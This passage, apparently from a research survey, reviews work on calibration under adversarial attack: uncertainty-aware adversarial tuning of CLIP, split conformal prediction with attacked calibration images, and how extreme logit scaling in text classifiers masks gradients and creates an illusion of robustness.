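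This answer would count as a success under robust accuracy because its label is still correct. But a system that refuses uncertain answers would reject the picture, so an attacker could make the system useless without causing any wrong answers. Cheng and colleagues propose adding such images, with their correct labels, to adversarial training.

### Adversarial tuning of CLIP

CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with short texts such as "This is a photo of a dog", so it can handle classes for which it had no labelled training images. Lu, Tao and colleagues (2026) found in *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* that attacks could make CLIP more certain than it was on the clean images, even as its accuracy collapsed.

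Their method, UCAT, fine-tunes CLIP's image encoder. Like EV-AT, it treats the outputs as evidence and penalises differences between the Dirichlet distributions for clean and attacked images. This keeps information that softmax discards. Adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged but multiplies every Dirichlet parameter α by the same factor, so the penalty also limits changes in how well the image matches the texts overall.

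After adversarial tuning on TinyImageNet alone, average accuracy over 16 datasets rose from 0.5% to 30.6% under AutoAttack with a budget of 1/255, while clean accuracy fell from 64.5% to 54.2%. An earlier method, TGA-ZSR, reached almost the same robust accuracy (30.5%) but only 49.9% clean accuracy. Comparing the probabilities instead of the Dirichlet distributions gave at most 45.1% clean and 29.1% robust accuracy.

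Lu and colleagues also report lower calibration error under attack and better error detection than earlier tuning methods achieved. Calibration under attack can therefore improve along with robustness, although the attack budget here is small and the model still mislabels most attacked images.

### Sets of labels under attack

Conformal prediction expresses uncertainty with a set of labels instead of a single confidence score. To include the true label 90% of the time, it works as follows with 1,000 labelled calibration images:

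1. For each image, calculate 1 minus the probability of the true label.
2. Take the 901st smallest result as the threshold Q.
3. For a new image, return every label with a probability of at least 1 − Q.

If Q is 0.65, an image with probabilities of 0.55 for cat, 0.40 for dog and 0.05 for frog gets the set "cat or dog". The 90% guarantee holds only if new images come from the same source as the calibration images, and an attack breaks that condition.

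Qian and Xing (2025), in *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks*, therefore attack the calibration images as well. This lowers the probabilities of the true labels, raises Q and lets more labels into the sets. In their experiments, the sets contained the true label more often when the calibration attack was stronger. Since the strength of a future attack is unknown, they aimed for sets that contain the true label 88% to 92% of the time, instead of exactly 90%. A suitable calibration attack kept the rate in this range for several strengths of attack on the test images.

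Adversarially trained networks produced much smaller sets of labels than ordinary networks did on MNIST, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. Smaller sets are more useful, but they don't show that the confidence scores are better calibrated. A network that is right more often under attack gives the true label a higher probability, so it needs fewer other labels to reach 90%.

The larger problem is that Qian and Xing used single-step FGSM for training, calibration and testing. Networks trained on FGSM can fail completely under PGD. If theirs did, the prediction sets would contain the true label much less often than intended, so these results need repeating with stronger attacks.

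### When bad calibration looks like robustness

A classifier's confidence can also mislead researchers about its robustness. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (Raina, Tan and colleagues, 2024) shows that extreme miscalibration in text classifiers, whether deliberate or accidental, can hide the information an attack needs, which is a form of gradient masking. The attack then fails, and the classifier appears robust.

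Multiplying all logits by 100 makes a classifier extremely over-confident and can stop PGD. Extreme under-confidence can also stop an attack. A typical attack on a text classifier replaces one word at a time and keeps the replacements that lower the probability of the correct class. If a three-class classifier divides its logits by a billion, its probabilities all round to one third in 32-bit arithmetic. Every replacement then appears to have no effect, even though some would bring the text much closer to a wrong label.

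A tester can check for this distortion by undoing it before attacking. The tester picks a temperature that makes the classifier's confidence reasonable on held-out examples, divides the logits by it, and attacks the rescaled classifier. Any altered text that fools the rescaled classifier also fools the original, because dividing by a positive number never changes which logit is highest. If the apparent robustness disappears, it came from the scale of the logits. Raina and colleagues recommend this step for every robustness test of a text classifier.

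The DLR loss in AutoAttack, which is used to test image classifiers, already partly guards against errors caused by the scale of the logits, because it doesn't depend on that scale. But it can't recover differences between logits that rounding has already erased, so the logits have to be rescaled before the network rounds them.
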